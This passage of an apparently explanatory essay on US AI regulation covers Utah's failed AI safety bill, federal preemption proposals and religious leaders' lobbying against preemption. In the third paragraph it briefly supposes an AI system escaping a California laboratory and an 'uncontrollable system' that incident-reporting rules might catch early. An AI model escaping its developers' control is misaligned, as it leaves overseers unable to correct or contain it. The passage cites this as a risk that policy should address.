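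The clearest comparison comes from Utah, where Republicans control the legislature and most legislators are Latter-day Saints. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked for Google, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if many minors could use their chatbots, publish child-protection plans. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

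The bill did not keep Fiefia from beating a sitting Republican senator in a June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, though AI may have been a small part of voters' decisions. He told a Washington panel in December that he would bring the bill back. He also suggested that states keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

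His division is reasonable in principle, since Utah can do little about a system that escapes from a laboratory in California. But Congress has passed no such law, so a state that gave up the subject now would leave it unregulated. The preemption proposals would have had much the same effect. Blackburn's compromise with Cruz made an exception for children's safety. The FRONTIER Act would also protect state laws on minors, but it would bar new state rules on audits and incident reports, the rules that might catch an uncontrollable system early.

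This matters for the religious campaign against preemption because the faith leaders based their case mainly on protecting children, workers and local government. A Republican who wanted their support could meet their most popular objection by promising to spare state child-safety laws, and the states would still lose their power over the most dangerous systems. Kim and Moore have both signed statements against building superintelligence under present conditions, so they could also raise the danger of such systems with Congress. The letters about state law that Kim signed do not include that argument.

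### How much evidence there is

The report about Hawley's bill is the only published claim that religious advisers changed the text of Republican AI legislation. Hawley's staff could confirm or correct it by comparing drafts. Nobody has published a similar account for the moratorium, such as a statement from Blackburn's office that a pastor's call made her withdraw from the deal.

Most of the other testimony comes from people with an interest in the answer. MacKenzie told Chow that some members of Congress, "especially on the right, are really guided by their faith", and that faith leaders therefore have a real impact on them. He may well be right, but his organisation promotes faith leaders' letters and wants lawmakers to take them seriously. Granado's job is to get Congress to listen to the bishops. A complaint from an opponent that churches had lost him a vote would be more persuasive.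 The Associated Press reported no such complaint from Cruz, who said when he conceded defeat on the Senate floor that China, liberal politicians and "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased.

The Senate has too few Republicans to settle this question statistically, since there are only 53 and only about four took an early stand. State legislatures offer a better chance. In 2006 the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with advocacy groups lobbying New Hampshire legislators for a workplace smoking ban. He randomly chose which legislators would receive emails from the groups' supporters, and those who did were considerably more likely to vote for the ban. A religious coalition could run the same test on one of each year's hundreds of state AI bills by having pastors write to a random half of the Republican members. Lobbyists would be very reluctant to do this, because they would have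 to leave the other half alone until the vote.
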